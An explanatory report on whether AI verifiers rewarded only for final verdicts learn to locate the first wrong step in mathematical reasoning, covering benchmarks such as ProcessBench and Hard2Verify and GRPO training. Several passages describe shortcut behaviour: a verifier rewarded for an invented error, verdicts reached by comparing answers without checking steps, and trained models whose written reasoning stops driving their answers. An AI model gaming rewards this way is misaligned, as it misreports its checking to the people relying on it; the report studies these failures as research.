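# Can a Verifier Trained Only on Final Correctness Learn to Locate Errors in Reasoning?

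## Verifiers, outcome rewards and the question they raise

A verifier is a machine-learning model that checks whether a worked solution to a problem is correct. Researchers build verifiers mainly for mathematics, where large language models write long solutions that sound convincing even when they are wrong. Some verifiers only judge the whole solution, while others also identify the first incorrect step, a task called error localisation. The most direct way to train a verifier for this task is to pay people to mark individual steps, which is slow and expensive. Some researchers report that a cheaper method, rewarding a verifier only for its overall judgement, also makes it better at locating the faulty step.

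### A solution with a mistake in its third step

A small example comes from Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*. Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He takes Netflix for 10 dollars instead, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each but come 20% cheaper as a bundle. How much does he save? Laid out in five steps, a language model's answer was:

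1. Tim pays 60 dollars for cable.
2. Netflix costs 10 dollars.
3. The Hulu and Disney Plus bundle costs 10 × 80% = 8 dollars.
4. Streaming therefore costs 10 + 8 = 18 dollars.
5. Tim saves 60 − 18 = 42 dollars.

Step 3 is wrong because it doesn't account for the word "each". The bundle costs 20 × 80% = 16 dollars, and the saving is 34 dollars. The arithmetic in steps 4 and 5 is correct, but it uses a wrong number.

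The written steps are called a reasoning trace, and the model that wrote them is the generator. The verifier reads the problem and the trace, normally without an answer key, and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had the generator write 100 solutions to each test problem and the verifier score them, and the system returned the solution with the highest score. Later work has kept this way of pairing the two models. Some recent papers use "verifier" in a second sense. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), for instance, it means a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. Here, "answer checker" means that kind of program, and "verifier" always means a trained model.

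### What the labels cost

An outcome label covers a whole trace. Tim's solution ends in 42 and the answer key has 34, so its outcome label is "incorrect". Step labels cover single steps, so steps 1 and 2 of his solution are labeled "correct" and step 3 "incorrect". A learner given only the outcome label can infer that the solution contains an error, but not which step it is in.

When problems have short answers, an answer checker can produce outcome labels with almost no effort. Step labels need a reader who can follow the mathematics. The best-known collection of step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI researchers assembled for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). It holds about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the collection they stopped at the first negative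 step. To join the main phase, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of a 30-question screening test. An earlier DeepMind team collected a much smaller set on grade-school problems for *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022). The team dropped about a fifth of its data because annotators agreed too rarely or the problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels.

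Labeling steps takes much more work when the mathematics is harder. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed over 500 hours of expert work to label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-style problems. That is about 16 minutes per step, or two and a half hours per solution, including three rounds of review.

### Scores and written checks

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from outcome labels. It gives each trace a score r between 0 and 1, and training minimises the loss

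−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)],

where y is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for an incorrect one, so a confident score in the wrong direction costs a great deal. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, and its loss adds up the same expression over the steps, each with its own label. Most models of both kinds output numbers and no explanation. Zhang and colleagues' score-only model, for one, gave Tim's flawed solution 0.999.

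A generative verifier writes out its checking before it gives a verdict. The one that Zhang and colleagues trained checked the same trace, marked step 3 as incorrect, computed the right price of 16 dollars and answered "No". Its probability of "Yes", averaged over repeated checks, was 0.0015. But it had learned by imitating written checks that already contained examples of error-finding. The model that produced those checks had been given a reference solution, which made errors easier to point out. The Tim example therefore shows that a generative verifier can locate an error, but not whether it could have learned to do so from verdicts alone.

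### Rewarding the better half of a group

Reinforcement learning replaces imitation with trial and scoring: the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model samples n responses, which receive rewards r₁ to rₙ. The advantage of response i is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

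Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … rₙ)) / std(r₁ … rₙ)

When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token (word or word fragment) in a response receives that response's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens in responses that score above the group average and lowers it for tokens in those that score below, while a clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the updates small. *OR Else* (2026) points out that how much the model can learn from a group depends on how much the group's rewards vary. If all n responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero.

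Suppose a verifier reads Tim's solution four times, earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and is right twice. The mean and standard deviation of its rewards are both 0.5.

| Response | Error reported | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 3 ignores "each" | Incorrect | 1 | +1 |
| B | Step 5 subtracts wrongly | Incorrect | 1 | +1 |
| C | None | Correct | 0 | −1 |
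| D | None | Correct | 0 | −1 |

Response B invented its error, since 60 − 18 is indeed 42. It still gets the same advantage as response A.

### The question

A verdict-only reward depends on the verifier's verdict and on whether its output follows the required format, but not on which step it names as wrong. The question is whether a generative verifier trained with this reward becomes more accurate at naming the first wrong step in flawed traces and at reporting no wrong step in sound ones. Researchers can test this on traces where humans have marked the first error, such as those in the ProcessBench benchmark, as long as training doesn't use those marks.

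The table gives a reason for doubt, but it shows only one trace, and training uses many. A verifier that invents errors, as response B does, will also reject sound solutions and lose reward on them, whereas real checking earns reward on both sound and flawed solutions. Lightman and colleagues make a related observation that when human labellers have no easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. But a verifier can solve Tim's problem from scratch, get 34, see 42 at the bottom of the trace and return the right verdict without looking at step 3. Experiments are needed to determine which of these habits training strengthens.

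Verifiers whose reward depends on steps fall outside the question, because that reward directly trains them to locate errors. *Scout*, the verifier in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), earns reward when its step-by-step judgements match the true step labels. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a second model grades the proof verifier's output, giving 1.0 for an exact match, 0.75 or 0.5 for looser matches, and 0 for the wrong verdict.

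### Four meanings of "outcome only"

Papers attach the word "outcome" to at least four training procedures, and only one of them answers the question as posed.

The most familiar use of outcome rewards is to train a model to solve problems. An answer checker gives the generator 1 for answering 34 and 0 for answering 42. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1, whose developers reported that the model began to revisit and re-evaluate its own earlier steps without being programmed to. The claim about verifiers is based on an analogy with such results. They are only indirect evidence for it, because the model in training solves problems and does not judge someone else's solution. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible traces, reinforcement learning from outcomes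 is statistically no harder than learning from step-level feedback. This is also indirect evidence, because the theorem is about learning to act well, and a model can do that without being able to identify where another trace failed.

The procedure in the table rewards a verifier for its verdict, so it directly tests whether the verifier also learns to locate errors. *RL Tango* (2025) used this procedure and reported that step judgements improved during training.

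A third procedure trains a scorer on outcome labels and then reads its scores partway through the trace. Cobbe and colleagues had their verifier predict correctness after every token, and Uesato and colleagues had theirs do so after every step. Every position in a trace gets the same label, so even Tim's first two steps, which are sound, are labelled "incorrect" in training. But across many traces, solutions that start with sound steps reach the right answer more often, so the score after a sound start should be higher, and a sudden drop may mark an error. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that scoring every token trains a model to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising final answers. This procedure is the closest to the one this report asks about because it also uses only outcome labels, but the model writes no checks and its verdicts are not trained by reinforcement learning.

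The last procedure derives step labels from outcomes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, took a partial solution, let a model finish it eight times, and counted how many of these rollouts reached the known answer. The fraction that succeeded estimates the step's value. A cruder version labels the step good if even one rollout succeeded, so a mistake that the model sometimes corrects later can pass as a good step. No human labels the steps, but the PRM trained on these labels still receives a separate target for each one. If it localises errors well, that is evidence that step labels can be produced without human annotators, but it doesn't show whether a verifier can do without step labels.

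### A matching answer or an expert's judgement

Most outcome labels record whether the final answer matches the key, and such a label can be wrong about the reasoning. Suppose Tim's solution had a second slip in step 4, adding 10 and 8 to get 26. Step 5 would then give 34, which matches the key, so the trace would be labelled correct despite its two bad steps. A verifier that caught the bundle error and answered "incorrect" would get no reward, so on traces like this, rewarding only the verdict discourages the verifier from locating errors.

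Answer checkers also reject correct answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested several checkers on correct answers that had been rewritten without changing their meaning, and found that a trailing full stop or a line break accounted for most of the errors.

The other kind of label records an expert's judgement of the whole argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) uses this kind because a proof usually has no final answer to match. Mathematicians scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic was sound but had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. In the first training stage, the verifier earned 1 − |s′ − s| for a correctly formatted output, where s′ was its predicted score and s was the expert's. The reward did not depend on which faults the verifier listed, so this stage also tests the question directly. However, the label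 is based on much more information than a final-answer check, because an expert read every step before giving a single score.

Lightman and colleagues trained scorers on two sets of outcome labels for the same solutions. One set came from checking final answers, and the other came from a large process reward model (PRM) that had assessed every step. Scorers trained on the PRM's labels were noticeably better at picking out correct solutions. The researchers considered those labels the fairer baseline because they believed that MATH, the dataset they used, overstates the problem of correct answers reached by wrong reasoning, but they left readers to draw their own conclusions.

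### Why the answer matters

If training on verdicts alone is enough, nobody needs to collect another dataset of human step labels like PRM800K for problems with checkable answers. According to *ScalePRM* (2025), existing ways of getting step labels depend on human annotators or known answers. Training with a verdict-only reward would need only the known answers. This would save less work for proofs, because an expert who decides that a proof is flawed has usually already found a flaw and can note where it is in little extra time.

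Locating errors would also give generators better feedback. Under GRPO with an outcome reward, training on a failed solution lowers the probability of all its tokens, so Tim's correct first two steps are penalised along with the third. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) proposes rewarding the steps before the first error and applying penalties only after it. This method gave better results on several reasoning benchmarks than rewarding final answers alone. It depends on locating the error accurately, because placing the error one step too late rewards the mistake.

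Locating errors would also help the people who have to check what models write. Checking an olympiad solution takes two and a half hours, and a verdict of "incorrect" leaves most of that work undone, whereas a reader can check a named step fairly quickly. Verifiers that only compare final answers don't identify the faulty step, and those that go through long reasoning step by step struggle when its structure is complicated, as *OPV* (2025) notes. Errors are even harder to locate in long records of AI agents at work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that even the strongest general-purpose models pinpointed the first mistake in only a minority of these records.

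## What counts as locating an error, and how it is measured

A test of error localisation needs traces whose first error is known and a rule for scoring the verifier's answers. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides both, and many later papers use its format. Its score mixes two abilities, and a verifier trained only on verdicts could improve at one without improving at the other.

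### The earliest wrong step

The verifier receives a problem and a trace of n steps, s₀ to sₙ₋₁, and outputs one number from {−1, 0, 1, …, n − 1}. An output of −1 means every step is correct. Any other output is the position of the earliest error. Counting starts at 0, so the right output for Tim's solution is 2, the third step.

Only the earliest error counts, because readers can reasonably disagree about the steps after it. Tim's fourth step correctly adds a wrong number, so one reader might accept it and another might reject it, but both would agree that the third step is wrong.

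Annotators looked for four main kinds of error:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, where the solution misunderstands the problem or a mathematical idea
- completeness errors, where the solution leaves out a condition or justification that it needs in order to be valid

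The annotators could also mark other kinds of error, but they did not record which kind they found. A ProcessBench score therefore does not show which kinds a verifier misses.

### How experts labelled the traces

ProcessBench has 3,400 traces in four subsets, each named after the public collection that supplied its problems.

| Subset | Level | Flawed traces | Sound traces | Average steps in flawed traces |
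|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 207 | 193 | 5.3 |
| MATH | Competition | 594 | 406 | 6.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 661 | 339 | 8.9 |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 759 | 241 | 8.6 |

Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some wrote many tiny paragraphs and others a few long ones, so Zheng and colleagues had another model change the paragraph breaks but not the text. Each paragraph counts as a step, and the step with the error is easier to pick when there are only three.

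Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled each trace. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and then, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same answer. The team discarded traces on which no three experts agreed, and about 30% of traces were lost during annotation. Even these experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem, so the team gave them reference solutions.

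The procedure makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the traces where the location of the error is most debatable. Scores may therefore be higher than they would be on an unfiltered sample. Disagreement was common even among the traces that were kept. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the sound traces but only 48% of the flawed ones.

### The F1 score

Let a be the share of flawed traces for which the verifier outputs exactly the right position, and b the share of sound traces for which it outputs −1. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the two:

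F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier that correctly locates the error in 60% of flawed traces and passes 90% of sound ones has an F1 of 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72, usually written as 72. The ordinary average would be 75. The difference is much larger when the two accuracies are far apart. A verifier that passes every trace gets 0% on flawed traces and 100% on sound ones, so its average is 50 but its F1 is 0.

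The F1 score in ProcessBench differs from the usual F1 in statistics, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Pandit and colleagues call the ProcessBench version "balanced F1" to avoid confusion. The overall benchmark score is the unweighted average of the four subset scores, so each GSM8K trace counts two and a half times as much as a trace from any other subset.

When a verifier only outputs a number for each step, the evaluator picks a threshold, and the first step that scores below it counts as the verifier's predicted error. For these verifiers, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K and used it on all four subsets.

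### Rejecting a trace and naming the step

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) distinguishes three mistakes a verifier can make: missing an error, rejecting a sound trace, and rejecting a flawed trace but identifying the wrong step as the error. F1 treats a missed error and a wrongly located one as the same failure, although the verdict is wrong only in the first case.

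Suppose a verifier reads 100 flawed traces, rejects 80 and names the right step in 50. Three percentages describe its performance:

- Its verdict recall, the share of flawed traces it rejects, is 80%.
- Its localisation accuracy, the share of flawed traces in which it names the right step, is 50%.
- Its localisation accuracy among rejected traces is 50/80, or 62.5%.

The second figure is the product of the other two and the only one of the three used to compute F1. A different verifier might reject only 50 flawed traces but identify the right step every time. If both verifiers pass 90% of sound traces, they both have an F1 of 64, even though the first often identifies the wrong step.

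This makes it hard to interpret a gain after verdict-only training. For example, training might raise a verifier's verdict recall from 60% to 90% while its localisation accuracy among rejected traces stays at 62.5%. Its overall localisation accuracy would rise from 37.5% to 56%, and if it still passed 90% of sound traces, its F1 would rise from 53 to 69. The verifier would detect more errors, which is useful, but it would be no better at locating them in the traces it rejects.

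The localisation rate among rejected traces can also mislead. It can fall when a verifier improves, if the verifier starts to reject traces with subtler errors that are harder to locate. Researchers need to report all three figures, along with the share of sound traces the verifier accepts.

Hard2Verify, an olympiad-level benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, reports enough detail about GPT-5 to calculate these figures. GPT-5 labelled every step of each solution, and the researchers scored those labels for both the overall verdict and the position of the first error. The reported averages imply that GPT-5 rejected about 94% of flawed solutions but found the first wrong step in only about 68%. So in roughly a quarter of the flawed solutions, it gave the right verdict but misidentified the first wrong step.

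Scores can also change without any training. When Zhou and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to recalculate and be as critical as possible, its average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 65.9 to 69.9. A majority vote over four attempts raised it to 72.2. A claim that training improved localisation is convincing only if the verifier had the same prompt and number of attempts before and after.

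### What guessing would score

Picking a step at random from a flawed trace of n steps locates the error with probability 1/n. Based on the average lengths in the table, that is about 19% on GSM8K, 15% on MATH, 11% on OlympiadBench and 12% on Omni-MATH. The exact rates are slightly higher because short traces raise the average of 1/n more than long traces lower it. The 62.5% in the example above would be far better than chance on any of these subsets.

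Uniform guessing is a weak baseline, however. Many errors in GSM8K and MATH traces fall in the first four steps, and many in the two olympiad subsets fall between the second and sixth. A verifier that always chose the second step might beat uniform guessing without reading the trace. A fairer baseline would always choose the most common error position in each subset.

Pandit and colleagues instead define random guessing as 50% accuracy on both flawed and sound solutions, which gives an F1 of 50. That is chance level for a yes-or-no verdict, but chance is lower when the verifier must also name the step. Their solutions have 9.3 steps on average, so a verifier that tossed a coin for its verdict and then picked a step at random would be right on about 5% of flawed solutions and have an F1 of about 10. Some of the verifiers they describe as worse than random, with scores in the 30s, are therefore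 well above chance at locating errors.

### Right answers with wrong steps

A verifier could correctly judge most ProcessBench traces as flawed or sound by using the shortcut described earlier, comparing answers without reading the steps. All 1,700 traces with a wrong final answer are flawed, because the team removed the rare ones in which experts found no error, and all 1,179 sound traces end in the right answer. A verifier that always solved the problem correctly and only compared answers would therefore pass every sound trace and reject 1,700 of the 2,221 flawed ones. Its verdict recall would be 77%, and the harmonic mean of its verdict accuracies on flawed and sound traces would be 87%.

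The shortcut fails on the other 521 flawed traces, which contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. They are a large share of the traces with right answers, except on the easiest problems:

| Subset | Traces with the right answer | Of these, traces with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

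These traces are the strictest test of a verifier trained on final-answer labels. Comparing answers gives the wrong verdict on all of them, and the verifier was rewarded in training for passing such traces. If it still finds the wrong step, it must have learned a way of checking reasoning that its reward did not directly encourage. Failure is harder to interpret, because the verifier may detect the error but have learned to ignore it. Training a verifier on experts' judgements of whole proofs avoids this conflict between earning reward and reporting errors.

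The standard F1 score combines these 521 traces with the traces that have wrong final answers. But the ProcessBench data include whether each final answer is correct, so researchers can score them separately. The GSM8K group has only seven traces, which is too few to be useful.

### Planted errors and strict marking

The errors in ProcessBench are ones that models made while trying to solve the problem. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead uses planted errors, which GPT-4o introduced by rewriting fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular kinds of mistake. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels, divided into nine categories. These include false statements, steps that contradict each other, and missing conditions. One category has no errors and tests whether a verifier accepts several correct solutions to the same problem.

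Planting errors gives control over their type, which ProcessBench lacks, but it also has drawbacks. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found that just over 92% of the changes were correct and reasonable, so several percent may not be. Pandit and colleagues object that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally. One PRMBench category also counts redundant steps as errors, even when they are true, so a verifier that looks only for mathematical mistakes would pass those steps and lose points.

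PRMBench's main score is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for faulty steps and one for sound steps. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes it as a plain average. Random labels score 50 and people score 83.8. PRMBench scores are not comparable with ProcessBench scores, because PRMBench covers every step and not only the first error.

Song and colleagues also tested whether verifiers that are good at choosing correct solutions are good at finding faulty steps. Seven process reward models each chose the best of eight solutions to a set of problems, and their success had almost no correlation with their PRMBench scores (−0.05). Math-Shepherd's model had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven, 47.0, but chose solutions slightly better than the model with the highest score. This is modest evidence, because the seven were so close at choosing solutions that a relationship would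 have been hard to detect. It is still a reason not to treat success at choosing solutions as proof that a verifier can locate errors.

Hard2Verify is closer to how people mark olympiad papers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions. Annotators marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough support, or depended on an earlier wrong step. Under this rule, 780 of the 1,860 steps are wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

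About 79% of the Hard2Verify problems are open-ended, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench. An open-ended problem has no short answer to match, so solving it and comparing answers is much less useful. Hard2Verify has three tasks: labelling every step, judging the whole solution, and naming the first error. A verifier can name the first error by giving its position directly or by labelling all the steps and taking the first wrong one. Labelling all the steps, rather than giving the position directly, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 52 to 63 but lowered the F1 of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, from 45 to 34.

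The first error in a proof may be minor and a later one fatal. In *AdvancedMathBench*, experts therefore keep reading after a minor slip and record both recoverable errors, which a small correction would fix, and the first fatal error, which breaks the argument. One example is a proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. Step 5 uses the wrong sign convention, which is easy to repair, but step 9 makes a fatal error by assuming without proof that a shortest curve exists. A test that recorded only the first mistake could label this proof's error as step 5, and a verifier that found the fatal error in step 9 would then get no credit.

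### A true step without a reason

The rules differ most when a step is true but the solution gives no reason for it. Consider a short proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. The product (n − 1)n(n + 1) is divisible by 6.
3. Therefore n³ − n is divisible by 6.

Step 2 is true, because among three consecutive whole numbers at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3. But the proof doesn't mention this. The four sets of rules would probably lead to different labels:

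| Test | Rule | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | A missing reason is an error only if it affects the validity of the solution | No error, or step 2 if the annotators think the gap matters |
| PRMBench | The errors are the ones GPT-4o planted | No error, unless GPT-4o removed the reason on purpose |
| Hard2Verify | An unsupported step is wrong, and so is anything derived from it | Steps 2 and 3 wrong |
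| *AdvancedMathBench* | A gap that a short addition would fix is recoverable | Recoverable error in step 2, no fatal error |

A verifier can therefore lose points because it learned a different standard, even if it gets the mathematics of the proof right. Training on final-answer labels is likely to produce a lenient standard, since a true but unexplained step usually leads to the right answer. Such a verifier may do badly on Hard2Verify partly for this reason.

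*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem. The researchers trained a verifier on step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and the labels marked unjustified steps as wrong. On four benchmarks the verifier did better than one trained on PRM800K's human labels, but on ProcessBench it scored 8 points lower. In a longer run of the same kind, the verifier flagged a step before the one experts had marked in a growing number of ProcessBench traces, rising from 158 to 379. The researchers think the difference in standards explains most of the gap, though they have not tested this directly.

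The standards also conflict over the steps that follow an error. Hard2Verify requires a verifier to reject later steps that depend on the error, while PRMBench's usual score treats only the planted errors as wrong. A verifier that rejects everything after the first error would therefore lose points on PRMBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues dropped PRMBench's usual score and measured only whether a verifier found the first error.

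Small differences near the top of the ProcessBench scale are also hard to interpret. Four commercial models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 80 and 85 in one team's tests, while Zheng and colleagues had measured 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini in 2024. The newer models are surely not worse at mathematics, but the two teams used different prompts. Mistaken or debatable labels may also limit how high a good verifier can score.

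### Grading written error reports

A verifier can give the right position for an error and still explain the error incorrectly. For Tim's solution, it could output 2 with the explanation that 80% of 10 is 9. ProcessBench would give this full credit because it scores only the position. To catch such cases, researchers use a meta-verifier, a second model that judges whether the errors a verifier reports are real and support its verdict.

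In *AdvancedMathBench*, the meta-verifier is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It receives the problem, the proof, the verifier's report and an expert's notes on what is wrong. It is told to treat the notes as the truth and not to regrade the proof. A reported error counts as a match only if it is in the same step as the expert's, has essentially the same explanation, and is supported by the text of the proof. The meta-verifier then chooses one of the four grades described earlier. A report that rejects a flawed proof but misses its fatal error still gets 0.5, so the average grade includes some credit for the verdict alone.

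When the meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, has the expert's notes, it mostly has to compare two pieces of writing, and it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. Without the notes, it would have to check the mathematics to decide whether a reported error is real. The same model did poorly when it judged whole proofs directly, accepting 95% of the valid ones but rejecting only 39% of the invalid ones. Judging a single reported error may be easier, because the model is told where to look. But a model that often overlooks real flaws is still likely to dismiss some accurate reports as false alarms.

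When a judge and a label disagree, it can also be hard to tell which is wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read proofs without seeing the labels from their Lean-based method. It found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled as flawed. A second check suggested that many of the labels were wrong, because the formal version of a step had failed for technical reasons even though the mathematics was correct. The researchers removed the worst-affected categories from their data. But Claude Opus 5 was also the judge in the second check, so no independent expert determined whether the judge or the labels were right.

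Adding more judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. On the final test set of 200 proofs, four commercial models all mislabelled the same 26, so a vote among them would have done little to prevent those errors. Some of these cases depended on the marking rules, such as whether a proof that stops before its conclusion counts as wrong at its last step.

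## The analogy with chain-of-thought, premise by premise

The expectation that verdict-only rewards will teach error localisation comes from what happened with generators. Many generators write a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that comes before an answer, and this reasoning improved under rewards that depended only on the answer. Applied to verifiers, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

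1. Outcome rewards alone produced useful step-by-step reasoning in generators.
2. They did so because such reasoning raises the chance of a reward.
3. Checking each step likewise raises the chance of a right verdict.
4. Therefore, rewarding verdicts alone should produce accurate checking of steps.

The evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning is strong, although researchers disagree about whether training creates the skill or strengthens one the model already has. The claim that reasoning grows because it earns reward holds on only some tasks. The premise about verifiers is the weakest, because a verifier can often reach the right verdict without finding the error.

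### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and trained it with GRPO, skipping the usual stage in which a model first imitates worked solutions. On maths problems, the model received one reward when a checker accepted its answer and another, equally weighted, when it put its reasoning between a pair of tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

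During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses became much longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches. In one response it squared both sides of an equation to remove the square roots, then wrote "Wait" and re-examined the derivation from the first line.

This is good evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning, but they weren't the only source of the model's reasoning. The prompt told the model to reason before answering, and the format reward enforced this. According to the developers, the base model had also seen a large amount of written reasoning in its pretraining data, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. They credit pretrained models' existing potential for complex reasoning. They also left proofs out of the training data because it is hard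 to determine whether a proof is correct, so the example provides little evidence about the kind of problem where verifiers would be most useful.

### Creating a skill or drawing it out

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this kind of training mostly draws out what the base model can already do. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

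A model that guesses often enough will sometimes reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems. The base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The researchers conclude that training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

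Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives base models too much credit for right answers with bad reasoning. Their alternative measure counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k they tested, up to 1,024. However, an 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning. The researchers spot-checked its judgments by hand, but their result still depends on how well this small model finds errors.

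Later work has not settled the dispute. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new abilities by combining simpler skills, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also supports the view that training adds new capacity. The most detailed evidence comes from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They let a base model write solutions but replaced its next token whenever the trained version of the model preferred a different one, which happened at about 4% of positions. Training had raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, and these replacements recovered 90.5% of that gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of it.

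The base model wrote almost all of the hybrid's text, which fits the view that training draws out existing skills. But a sampling method that makes a base model's likely responses even likelier gave no consistent gain on these problems. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later replacements either. So training changed only a few decisions, but the base model did not reliably make those decisions by itself.

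Drawing out an existing skill would be enough for verifiers, so a verdict-only reward could improve localisation in any model that already finds some errors, as Qwen3-8B does on ProcessBench without special training as a verifier. It would be hard to tell whether such training had created a new skill, though, because pass@k is almost useless for localisation. Tim's solution has five steps, so there are only six possible outputs, and a verifier that guesses at random will almost certainly name the right step at least once in 100 attempts. Comparing the trained verifier with a majority vote over many attempts by the untrained one would be more informative.

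### When reasoning earns the reward

Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why outcome rewards should favour correct reasoning. Let p be the probability that a model's reasoning is correct, α the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the chance of a right answer after incorrect reasoning. The average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. If the group of sampled responses is large and its rewards have standard deviation σ, the expected GRPO advantages are:

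- correct reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- incorrect reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

Whenever α is greater than β, correct reasoning has a positive expected advantage and becomes more likely. With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the expected advantage is about +1.0 for correct reasoning and −0.4 for incorrect reasoning. If α and β are equal, both advantages are zero and training doesn't improve the reasoning. The theorem assumes that α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues justify this by saying that pretraining gives models strong logical habits, but the assumption may not hold on a given task.

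Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how much models rely on the reasoning they write. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can mark. The reward depended only on the answer. They measured two properties of the reasoning before and after training.

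Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability pₖ of the answer it had given after its full reasoning of T tokens. They then averaged the difference between each pₖ and the final probability:

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If a model assigns its answer a 90% probability both before it writes anything and at the end, its CIR is close to zero.

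Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader can follow the reasoning to an answer. Another model, GPT-4o mini, reads the reasoning with any explicit statement of the answer removed, and predicts the answer once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient, since reasoning that skips steps can still pass.

Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, so the model had effectively settled on its answer before it started to reason. On a task that involves a series of operations on a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. On a number puzzle called futoshiki, another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its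 prompt.

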